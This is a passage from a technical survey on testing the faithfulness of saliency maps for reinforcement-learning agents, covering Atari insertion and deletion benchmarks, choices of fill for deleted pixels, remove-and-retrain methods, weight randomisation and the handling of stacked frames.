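Huber and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of Q-value and advantage readings. They trained a separate DQN with four stacked frames as input on each of Breakout, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. DQNs play the first two games well and the last two badly. The researchers made saliency maps with occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME, using three ways of cutting the screen into regions for LIME. They then ran an insertion test on 1,000 states per game. The test started from an input of all black or all random noise and restored 84 screen positions at a time, about 1.2% of the total. They ran every test twice, once reading the Q-value of the chosen action as a measure of the state's value, and once reading the advantage as defined above.

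Q-values are harder to average over states than class probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. The Ms. Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others, so a few states could dominate the average. Huber and colleagues tried two corrections on 28 variants of occlusion maps and kept the version, corrected or not, that varied least between states. For Q-values, dividing each curve by the intact output reduced the standard deviation from 5.2–10.2 to 1.1–2.1. For advantages, the same division increased the variation, probably because an advantage is often close to zero, so they left those curves uncorrected. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 was the worst option for both. The agents sometimes gave a fully blanked screen a higher value than the real one, and the rescaling then inverted the curve.

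They also searched 4,918 parameter settings for the saliency methods and, among those that took up to three seconds per map, kept the ones that scored best on the insertion test. The results are therefore close to the best each method can do within that time. With black fill, the average scores were as follows (higher is better; the LIME column shows the best of the three variants).

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
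|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
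| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | **1.11** | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA scored best on the advantage in three of the four games. On the Q-value, occlusion scored best in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite and came close behind LIME in Space Invaders. In Frostbite, SARFA scored barely a quarter as high as occlusion on the Q-value but twice as high on the advantage, so which of the two methods looks better depends on the output tested.

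The maps themselves fit this pattern. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while all the other methods often did. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but a player does not need it to decide which way to turn.

Part of the result follows from how the methods work, though. Occlusion maps and the Q-value test both follow the chosen action's Q-value, while the softmax share that SARFA uses, like the advantage, does not change when all Q-values shift by the same amount. Each method tends to score best on the output it was built from. This strongly supports choosing a map that fits the question, but it doesn't show that SARFA captures how the agent chooses actions better than a method built from, say, the chosen action's margin over the next-best action.

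Some scores are also strangely large. After division by the intact output, every Q-value curve ends at 1. If the fraction of restored pixels runs from 0 to 1, occlusion's 5.65 on Frostbite means that the agent valued the partly restored screens, on average, at more than five times the intact one. States with an intact value close to zero probably account for some of this, since dividing by a small number inflates the whole curve. But a map also scores higher when it restores pixels that make the network overestimate the Q-value while little else is visible, which is hardly what people mean by a faithful map. A score for how soon the curve settles near 1 would avoid this flaw.

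With random noise in place of black, the ranking no longer held. On the advantage, random maps beat every method in Frostbite (0.40, against 0.38 for the best method) and in Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). These margins are tiny next to standard deviations of 1.2 and about 4, suggesting that no method could be distinguished from chance in these two games. RISE did best on the Q-value in three games, though it beat random maps only slightly in Frostbite.

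Huber and colleagues then changed the fill that occlusion and SARFA use to make their maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, switching from black to gray patches raised occlusion's Q-value score from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used random noise as its fill, but lowered it from 3.08 to 0.32, below the random maps, when the test used black. The fill used to make a map has to suit the fill used to test it, whichever output the test reads.

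Huber and colleagues conclude that no method answers the general question of what was most relevant to the agent's decision, and advise researchers to choose a narrower question first. They tested only one trained network per game, and the 1,000 states come from a continuous stream of play, so neighbouring states are far from independent. At least in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, the differences are large enough for the conclusion to hold despite both limitations.

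### Randomising the weights

A map can score badly on every output because the saliency method barely uses the network's outputs. Huber and colleagues checked for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back one layer at a time. After each step they redrew the map and measured its similarity to the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal, so one that stays much the same cannot explain the learned policy.

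Most of the methods passed, but maps from the blur method stayed similar after the output layer lost its learned weights. The output layer turns hidden activations into Q-values for particular actions, so this is a serious failure for a method meant to explain a choice of action. Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Covering circles with black instead of blurring them made little difference. The blur method's formula sums squared changes over all actions, and replacing it with occlusion's formula, which uses only the chosen action, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

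They suggest that the original formula registers a general disturbance in the output layer. This could happen because, when blurring a patch strongly changes the last hidden layer, nearly any output weights, even random ones, will produce large changes in some of the outputs. The formula squares and adds up these changes, so the score is high. The change in a single output, however, depends on that output's own weights.

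LIME also looked suspicious on the similarity measure that compares edges. The cause was probably harmless, because LIME uses the same regions for the trained and the randomised network, so its maps have the same edges both times.

Passing this check is weak evidence in a method's favor. Huber and colleagues use it only to find methods that do not work. The repaired blur formula, for example, follows the chosen action's Q-value, so it can still highlight everything that affects the state's value.

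### Counting changed decisions

Instead of plotting an output, a test can count how often the agent's decision changes. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) does this for networks that plan delivery routes by choosing the next customer, one at a time, from a set of 50. The attribution maps rank customers, and the test damages the data of the top-ranked ones. Damaging the top customer changed the decision in 46% to 52% of steps across six policies. Damaging the top five raised the rate only to between 47% and 56%.

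The logarithm of the chosen customer's probability behaved differently. In all six policies, it fell less when the top three customers were deleted (by 3.6 to 5.4) than when only the top customer was deleted (by 6.0 to 8.0), possibly because the probability also depends on the other customers' scores, so lowering those scores can raise it again. Whatever the cause, a curve of probabilities from such a policy need not fall steadily, and the area under it is then hard to interpret.

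The highest possible flip rate varies from policy to policy. Some of Afifi's policies can choose only customers that satisfy every constraint, and at about a quarter of their steps only one such customer was left. The policy with the highest flip rate, 51.8%, had an alternative at 86% of its steps, while one with a flip rate of 47.1% had an alternative at 74%. If the rates count every step and the damage does not alter which customers are allowed, the first policy changed 60% of the decisions it could have changed and the second changed 64%, which reverses their order. Flip rates can also count changes that have no effect. In the Atari game Breakout, "fire" only launches the ball, so a switch from "stay" to "fire" in mid-rally counts as a changed decision but makes no difference to the game.

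Afifi also ran the test on copies of the policies with random weights. The trained policies changed their decisions about 1.7 times as often as the random copies for a standard attention network, and 3.5 to 4.2 times as often for two networks that process the customers as a graph. For the attention network, damaging the top customer changed 27% of the random copy's decisions but lowered the log-probability of its choice by an average of only 0.01. A nearly indifferent policy would be expected to behave this way, because almost any disturbance can change its decision. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the chosen customer led its best rival on the intact input. Afifi reports an average lead of about 2 logits and describes many of the decisions as close calls, though a lead of 2 makes the chosen customer about seven times as likely as its best rival.

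Three attribution methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a reference input) came within 0.02 of one another on the flip rate for the top customer. Yet they explained the attention network's decisions differently. Plain gradients put about 60% of the weight on capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients put over 40% on time windows. Afifi takes this as a sign that equally faithful maps can give different explanations. A simpler explanation is that the test could not distinguish the maps, because it deletes whole customers and so removes a customer's demand and time window together. The finding is therefore a reason for care in choosing the unit of deletion as well as the output.

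*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of reading. Its AIM measure replaces the top-ranked features with zeros and records how often the policy still prefers the same action, so lower is better. Its PGI measure adds a little noise to those features instead and records how far the prediction for the original action moves, so higher is better. AUM and PGU apply the same two tests, respectively, to the lowest-ranked features, so higher is better for AUM and lower is better for PGU. Each measure is the area under a curve of these results against the number of features changed.

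For a DQN on Breakout, Integrated Gradients had the worst AIM of five methods (0.292) and the best PGI (1.812). SARFA had the second-best AIM (0.253) and the worst PGI (1.225). Xiong and colleagues attribute the weak PGI and PGU results of SARFA and the blur method to those methods using changes across all actions, while PGI and PGU track only one. This explanation fits the Atari results of Huber and colleagues, but AIM and PGI also damage the input differently, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Xiong and colleagues ranked features by both signed and absolute scores and kept the better result. This can help only methods that produce negative scores, which SARFA and the blur method do not.

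Their results on Flappy Bird, where the player taps to keep a bird in the air, show how a policy that mostly picks one action can distort a count of changed decisions. The agent did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped. For six of the seven methods, the agent kept its original action more often when the top-ranked features were removed than when the lowest-ranked ones were. Integrated Gradients, for instance, scored 0.609 with the top-ranked features removed and 0.511 with the lowest-ranked removed. A network that nearly always does nothing may well do nothing on a blank input too, and the frames where it originally did nothing then count as unchanged decisions. Reporting the rate of changed decisions separately for frames where the agent flapped and frames where it did not would show whether a map had found anything that makes the bird flap.

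## What to put in place of deleted pixels

A deletion test runs the network on an altered input, whichever output it measures, and the fill value determines what the altered pixels look like. If the alteration puts the input off-distribution, the output may fall for that reason alone, and the fall is then not evidence for the saliency map.

### When the damage causes the drop

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much deleting pixels at random lowers the accuracy of a classifier, ResNet-50. The network labels 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour lowered its accuracy to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels were evidently enough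 to recognise most of the pictures, so the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

Milder damage can have the same effect. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) reports that deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels in photographs changed classifiers' predictions even when the content stayed mostly visible. In many of the paper's comparisons, the curves of real saliency maps were hard to tell from those of random ones. Convolutional networks, which most Atari policies use, may be especially sensitive. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that when random parts of an image were removed, the predictions of a ResNet-50 changed sooner than those of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

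### Retraining on damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They draw a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then train five networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measure their accuracy, which should fall fast if the maps are good. On three image datasets, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random maps. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did much better than random.

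However, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which inputs matter for a model's accuracy, not which ones matter for a particular prediction. A saliency map is meant to show the latter.

Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to argue for retraining. Each case had sixteen numbers, only four of which depended on the answer. They ranked the other twelve highest, as the worst possible map would, and deleted the numbers in that order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until 75% of the numbers had been deleted. They conclude that the test without retraining gave a useless map a good score. But their formula also adds one shared random disturbance to all sixteen numbers, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the four. The trained model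 therefore probably relied on the twelve, and the early drop correctly reflected that. Retraining hid this because a new model can cancel the disturbance using the four numbers alone.

Retraining can also give a good map a bad score. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good map marks the object. Deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, so a new network can read the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, which counts against the map. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real maps. They trained a classifier on only the shapes of the holes, for a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full photographs.

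Their solution is a fill that makes the holes hard to find. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When a deleted pixel's neighbours are missing too, the fill method solves the equations for all missing pixels together, then adds a little random noise. The correlation between the rankings of eight saliency methods under most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first removal was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new fill.

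Retraining also made little difference with this fill. The rankings of saliency methods with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with the fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Scoring one saliency method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

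Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because tests can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a finished map can improve its ROAR and ROAD scores, although blurring adds no information about the network. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD alongside ordinary insertion and deletion scores, because the ordinary tests can leak information through the shape of the removed region.

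### Removing information without making the picture strange

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information a fill removes and how strange the filled image is to the network. It judges the first by how far the network's raw outputs fall, and the second by the distance between the network's internal activations for the filled image and those for the nearest training image. Among the usual fills, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. With most fills, the network still gave a confident label to an image made entirely of fill.

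They also found that the choice of fill greatly changed the deletion rankings of more than fifteen saliency methods but hardly changed the insertion rankings. The stable insertion rankings are misleading, because 80% of the insertion score came from images far off-distribution. Insertion therefore favours whichever map makes the image familiar to the network in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images close to normal ones.

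Even for a linear policy, the best saliency map depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. A linear policy's output is the sum of each pixel's brightness times a weight. In one example, a ball pixel has brightness 1 and weight 2, and an empty pixel has brightness 0 and weight 5. Turning the ball pixel black changes the output by 2, while turning the empty pixel black doesn't change it. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1 at the ball pixel and by 2.5 at the empty one. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input get the best deletion scores with black fill, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get the best scores with added noise.

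One proposed fill is an image optimised to bring the activations of the network's second-to-last layer to zero. It removed more information than the standard fills while staying closer to the training images. Part of that advantage is expected, because near-zero inputs to the last layer naturally produce low outputs. A new image also has to be optimised for each network.

Generative models can fill the deleted region with more natural-looking content. Cohen and colleagues use the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the 10% to 50% of an image that a map scores highest, so that it shows the classifier's second choice of label. The map gets credit only if the classifier then switches to that label, which excludes random switches to unrelated ones. For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first with the usual fills, whereas Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, did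 best in this test. The new rankings also matched people's preferences better, but that is stronger evidence that the preferred maps are plausible than that they are faithful. The amount of credit depends on a comparison between the saliency method's own maps before and after the repainting, so the method partly determines its own score.

Picard and colleagues also object that a generative fill can restore what was deleted. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a good map marks the snow, but the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again. The same could happen with a policy. A generator trained on Breakout screens would probably put a ball back, since nearly every screen has one.

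Researchers have not agreed on what should replace deleted pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores every saliency map with two different replacements, which at least shows when a ranking depends on the choice.

### Black fill on a black background

Huber and colleagues filled deleted pixels with black because it erases objects cleanly from most Atari screens, but their rankings changed when they used random noise instead. Blacking out the ball in Breakout produces a screen that also occurs in normal play, between losing one ball and serving the next. Such screens appear in the policy's training, so the drop in its output partly reflects the difference between a rally and a serve.

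Blacking out empty space that is already black leaves the input unchanged, so a black-fill test cannot detect that a policy relies on something being absent. For example, the tunnel in the Breakout wall is a black gap between bricks, so deleting it with black has no effect, even if the agent's estimate of the state's value depends heavily on it. Greydanus and colleagues could see the tunnel in their maps probably because they blurred the screen, which spreads the brightness of the neighbouring bricks into the gap.

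An empty background also makes the random-order control too easy to beat. Suppose 10% of the pixels on a screen are not black. Deleting a tenth of the pixels in random order leaves nine tenths of the visible content, while deleting the brightest pixels first removes all of it, without any knowledge of the policy. A brightness ranking would be a more demanding control. Hooker and colleagues used an edge detector for this purpose, and Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, used an edge map and a central blob alongside random maps.

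*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD's fill depends heavily on the properties of image data. Atari screens lack the smooth variation of photographs. If a map marks the whole ball, the fill replaces it with black and some faint noise, because the surrounding pixels are black. If a map marks scattered pixels inside the brick wall, interpolation restores them almost exactly, so the test deletes almost nothing.

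### Why an agent is hard to retrain

ROAR works for classifiers because the training photographs are fixed. The original network's saliency maps can mark what to remove from each photograph before the new network starts learning. An agent, however, collects its own training data by playing. A new agent that cannot see the marked pixels would explore differently and reach other screens. It would need the original's saliency maps even for screens that the original never reaches. Its return would measure how well an agent can learn to play without the marked pixels, which is poor evidence of what the original policy relies on. Hooker and colleagues and Rong and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so this objection is inferred from how agents learn, not from experiments.

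ROAR would also take a lot of computation. With five removal levels and five networks trained at each, it needs 25 new networks per saliency method. The Atari agents that Atrey and colleagues used took 40 million training steps each, so testing one method would take a billion steps.

The closest experiment comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns from recorded demonstrations and so doesn't have to explore. *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023) adapts ROAR by training several new models on demonstrations with some of the content masked and comparing their returns. Because these models are new, the scores show what a learner needs and only indirectly what an existing policy uses.

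Researchers can also train the network with some of its inputs missing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reconstruct text with some words masked, so masked words are familiar to the model when they later remove words to explain an output. An agent could likewise train with random patches of its screen missing. Researchers could then run the deletion test on the policy that plays, without retraining it. This works only for agents trained with the test in mind, and they may play differently from ordinary agents.

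### VisionMask: a map trained with its own fill

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, compared six saliency methods on policies for Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a highway-driving simulator. One of the six, VisionMask, is their own. It uses a second network that looks at the agent's input and produces a map for each available action. For action $i$ with map $m_i$, the method builds a masked input

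$$s_i=s\odot m_i+r\odot(1-m_i)$$

where $s$ is the original input and $r$ the fill. The agent, whose weights stay frozen, reads this input. Training then adjusts the maps towards three goals. The chosen action's map should lead the agent to choose that action, and the other actions' maps should not. The regions outside a map should leave the agent indifferent between actions. Finally, each map should cover only a small area.

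The scores below are the average probability of the chosen action, in per cent. The deletion score comes before the slash (lower is better) and the insertion score after it (higher is better). "Explainer" is an earlier trained method for image classifiers.

| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 27.0 / 30.2 | 36.3 / 38.0 | 14.3 / 21.4 | 32.7 / 37.7 | 35.1 / 11.2 | 20.0 / 23.6 |
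| RISE | **18.9** / 38.0 | 37.6 / 39.1 | 8.1 / 29.0 | 26.2 / 45.7 | 14.6 / 14.5 | 20.0 / 22.1 |
| Blur | 56.4 / 20.2 | 34.6 / 33.3 | 14.4 / 7.9 | 39.1 / 14.2 | 20.7 / 17.2 | 20.9 / 24.7 |
| SARFA | 55.6 / 21.4 | 33.3 / 33.4 | 7.6 / 8.7 | 18.8 / 15.6 | 16.7 / 17.4 | 20.4 / 25.6 |
| Explainer | 23.6 / 49.0 | 34.2 / 33.1 | 13.4 / 30.0 | 19.6 / 59.2 | 14.4 / 17.6 | 20.4 / 24.4 |
| VisionMask | 20.4 / **67.6** | **32.9** / **41.2** | **6.4** / **34.3** | **17.0** / **62.8** | **14.2** / **18.1** | **19.8** / **25.8** |

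VisionMask has the best score everywhere except on Mario deletion, where RISE beats it 18.9 to 20.4 (lower is better). On Mario insertion, RISE scores 38.0 and VisionMask 67.6. Similarly, SARFA is second best on deletion and second worst on insertion in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. Subtracting deletion from insertion, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, gives VisionMask 47.2 on Mario and RISE 19.1, which hides that the two tests rank them differently.

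The last two columns contain little information. The highway agent has five actions, so equal probabilities would give each action 20%, and every deletion score in that column is between 19.8% and 20.9%. The VizDoom agent has seven actions, so equal probabilities would give each 14.3%, and three of the six methods score within half a percentage point of that. Both agents are DQNs, so their "probabilities" probably come from Q-values that are close together.

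Zuo and colleagues also trained VisionMask on Mario with four different fills:

| Fill | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 20.4 | **67.5** |
| Black | **16.8** | 51.7 |
| Average colour | 18.2 | 54.5 |
| Blur | 25.0 | 56.9 |

Filling deleted pixels with black gives the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Zuo and colleagues chose the background colour as the best balance across all their measures. Changing only the fill moves the deletion score by 8.2 points, more than five times the gap between RISE and VisionMask on the same game, so that gap is too small to rank the two methods. Using the background colour also means choosing a fill for each game. Zuo and colleagues used an image of the empty sea with an empty oxygen bar for Seaquest and a constant blue for Ms. Pac-Man. Painting a maze wall in the background colour creates a passage that the game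 does not have.

The circularity objection applies strongly to VisionMask. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* gives pseudocode that fills deleted pixels by the same formula, with the same symbol $r$, as the training procedure. VisionMask was therefore trained to preserve the agent's action when only the marked pixels are visible, much as in an insertion test, and to make the agent indifferent between actions when those pixels are deleted, as in a deletion test. Scoring VisionMask on screens held back from training shows that it generalises to new screens, but this does not remove its advantage.

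Zuo and colleagues discount RISE's result for the same reason. RISE had the most stable maps, which they attribute to a similarity between its perturbations and those in the stability test. By that standard, VisionMask's lead over the untrained methods shows mainly that a network can learn to do well on the test. Its lead over Explainer, which also learns its maps, is better evidence that contrasting the actions helps.

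### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues avoid choosing a fill by editing the game state and letting the game draw the screen. They distinguish three kinds of edit. A distortion changes pixels without any matching change in the game state, and most fills are distortions. A semantics-preserving edit changes the game state but keeps the concept under study, as when a mirrored Breakout wall still has its tunnel. A "fat-hand" edit changes the concept too, for example by moving the player.

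"Exploratory Not Explanatory" uses Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the games' internal variables. It first turns an impression from a saliency map into a falsifiable claim with a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. For Breakout, the claim was that salient bricks meant the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The claim failed because the saliency did not follow the tunnel when experimenters moved it.

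The Amidar experiment tested the claim that the agent used the salient score display to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the display to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent lost reward mostly because it died early. Over the first 1,000 steps, changes in reward and changes in saliency correlated at only 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one of the correlations were insignificant. The agent does depend on the display, but the strength of the saliency barely predicted how much a given change would hurt the agent's performance.

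A third claim, based on watching the maps during play, was that enemies become salient when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the relation was weak and inconsistent. One enemy was somewhat more salient when near (a correlation of −0.275 with distance), and another was slightly more salient when far away (0.119). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther, the correlations for all five were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

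These experiments only partly avoid the off-distribution problem. The game can draw a score that counts down from 3,000, but the agent never saw one in training, so the unfamiliar input may cause part of its loss of reward. An edit in the middle of an episode can also make an object appear to jump, because the frame stack still holds the old screens.

In a simulator like Toybox, a tester could run a deletion test by removing the ball or a brick from the game state, having the game redraw the screen, and reading the policy's output. Whatever the game draws in the object's place would replace the fill. This works for whole objects but not single pixels, and someone has to build an editable version of each game. Recorded data and physical robots don't allow such edits. Atrey and colleagues suggest imitating some of them by moving pixels, as one could do for the Breakout wall, though that takes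 more work. They also expect repeated edits to work poorly on recurrent agents, whose memory carries over from one edit to the next.

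## Deleting pixels from a stack of frames

Deleting the ball from one frame of a stack also disrupts what a policy can infer by comparing frames. The size of this effect depends on the unit that the test deletes.

### The unit of deletion

Besides using a joint mask or a per-frame mask, a test can damage only the current frame, as the blur of Greydanus and colleagues does, or remove whole frames. For a stack of four 84 by 84 frames, the four units compare as follows:

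| Unit | What the map ranks | Meaning of "1% deleted" | What is left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mask | 7,056 screen positions | 71 positions in all four frames (284 values) | nothing |
| Per-frame mask | 28,224 values | 282 values in any frames | nothing |
| Current frame only | 7,056 values of the newest frame | 71 values | three intact older frames |
| Whole frames | 4 frames | impossible, as the smallest step is 25% | nothing |

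At a 1% budget, a joint mask and a per-frame mask delete almost the same number of values, but the joint mask uses more of its budget to remove a moving object. Suppose the ball covers 4 pixels in each of the four frames and never overlaps its earlier positions. A joint mask has to cover all 16 positions in every frame, or 0.23% of the screen. That deletes 64 values, 48 of which show something other than the ball. A per-frame mask deletes only the 16 values that show the ball, or 0.06% of the input. For a paddle of the same size that stands still, both masks need 0.06%. In a joint test, a map that marks moving objects therefore appears to need more deletion to remove what matters than a map that marks still ones.

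The difference disappears if the steps are large. The Atari benchmark of Huber and colleagues restored 84 screen positions per step, and a step that large can contain the whole ball under either mask. The curve then shows that the ball matters, but not in which frame.

Deleting pixels from only the current frame leaves the three older frames intact, so the curve ends at a different point and the output may never fall to its blank-screen level. The score is therefore not comparable with that of a test that deletes pixels from all four frames together. Deleting whole frames gives a curve of only four steps, but there are only sixteen combinations of kept and removed frames, so a tester can run all of them.

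### Maps with and without a time axis

A per-frame test needs a map that scores each frame separately. Input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all provide one. Occlusion can too, if the tester covers a patch in one frame at a time. With a patch at every fifth position in each direction, that takes 1,156 runs of the network, compared with 289 if each patch covers all four frames.

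Standard Grad-CAM gives only one map for the whole stack. Video networks whose filters extend over time have a milder form of the same problem. When such a network pools its activations over time, activation-based methods give adjacent frames the same map, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*.

RISE and LIME produce a single map if each random mask covers the same positions in every frame, but the tester can also use masks that differ between frames. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) adapted both methods to video in *REVEX*. Their version of RISE divides a clip into 4 × 7 × 7 = 196 blocks, with time as the first dimension. Their version of LIME groups similar pixels from neighbouring frames into about 200 regions. Both methods estimate the scores from 1,000 damaged copies of the clip. The same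 change would produce a map for each frame in a stack, but it would also create more regions and so require more runs for the same precision.

Testers sometimes need to convert one kind of map into the other, and the conversion can decide the result. Take a unit that detects change at one screen position:

$$f=w\,(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}})$$

A unit that responds only to the change in one pixel between two frames has gradient $w$ for the new frame and $-w$ for the old one. Adding the two gives zero, so a joint map (one score per position for the whole stack) built this way would rank that position last, even though the unit responds to nothing else. Adding the absolute values gives $2|w|$ and ranks it high. Copying a joint map into all four frames gives each position the same score in every frame, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which frame the test damages first.

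### A ball in four frames

Suppose the ball's horizontal position is 30 in the oldest frame, then 33, then 36, and 39 in the newest. Simple edits to the stack can leave very different situations on the screen:

| Edit | Ball's position, oldest frame first | Situation in the edited stack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 33, 36, 39 | at 39, moving right |
| Blank the ball in the newest frame | 30, 33, 36, none | hidden now, but heading for 39 |
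| Blank the ball in all four frames | none | no ball |
| Copy the previous frame over the newest | 30, 33, 36, 36 | at 36, just stopped |
| Copy the newest frame over the other three | 39, 39, 39, 39 | at 39, standing still |
| Reverse the order of the frames | 39, 36, 33, 30 | at 30, moving left |

Blanking the ball only in the newest frame removes little information. The older frames imply that the ball is now at 36 + (36 − 33) = 39, so a policy that extrapolates can act as before, and the test then understates how much the policy relies on the ball. Masking position 39 in all four frames has the same effect, because the ball was somewhere else in the three older frames.

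Any two frames determine the current position and speed of a ball moving at constant speed. Suppose a policy makes full use of this, giving "right" a probability of 0.90 if at least two frames show the ball, 0.60 if one does and 0.25 if none does. Deleting the ball frame by frame from a stack of four gives the curve 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.25 and a deletion score of 0.74. Another policy depends only on the ball in the newest frame, and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.25 when that ball is deleted. If the test deletes the newest ball first, the second policy's score is 0.33.

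Both policies end at 0.25 without the ball, so both depend on it to the same extent. The gap between 0.74 and 0.33 comes from the redundancy between frames and would remain even with a perfect map. For the policy that extrapolates, every order of deleting the four balls gives the same curve, so no ranking of them can score better than a random one.

A real policy may do worse than extrapolate the ball's position. In normal play, the ball is missing from only the newest frame just after it has dropped past the paddle, so a network might treat the blank as a lost ball. Extrapolation also gives the wrong answer if the ball bounced off a wall between the last two frames. How much a single-frame deletion understates the ball's importance therefore varies from screen to screen.

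Blanking the ball in all four frames removes both the object and its motion. Copying the newest frame over the older ones removes the motion but keeps the ball's position, so it is a useful test of whether the policy needs to know which way the ball is going. The test is imperfect because it also freezes the paddle and everything else on the screen, and the ball never hangs in mid-air in Breakout. Copying the previous frame over the newest is worse for this purpose because it also moves the ball back to where it was one step earlier. Reversing the order of the frames keeps every picture in the stack, but the policy then sees the ball moving in the opposite direction from a different position.

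A deletion can therefore remove content, remove motion or create false motion, and the probability of the original action alone does not show which of these happened. If the probability of "right" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when the ball vanishes, when it stops and when it reverses, all three edits add the same point to the curve. Recording the probabilities of the other actions helps to distinguish them. If "left" rises to 0.65, the policy has probably responded sensibly to a ball that now appears to be moving left. If the lost probability spreads evenly over the remaining actions, the cause is more likely to be lost information. This is only a rough guide, because some policies default to one action whenever the input is unusual.

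### Masks that follow a moving object

Researchers who study video classification, in which a network names the action in a short clip, have worked on these problems for longer than those who study policies. The simplest way to extend occlusion to video is to cover the same square in every frame. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) object that this hides a moving object in some frames and whatever is behind the object in the others.

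Their alternative starts with a grid of points on the first frame and a rectangle around each point. Optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, carries each point along, so that its rectangles form a bent tube through the clip. If a point leaves the picture, its tube ends there. The method merges tubes that move alike, because parts of one person tend to move together. It then compares the network's output with and without the merged region.

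In the example, the tube that starts on the ball would cover 30, 33, 36 and 39 in turn, removing the ball and little else. But the object gets a single score for the whole clip, so every frame gets the same relevance, as Gaya-Morey and colleagues note. They also note that the approach works poorly for objects that enter after the first frame. In Atari games, optical flow may also fail because a ball a few pixels wide can move further than its own width between frames. Tracking the ball by its coordinates in the console's memory would probably work better.

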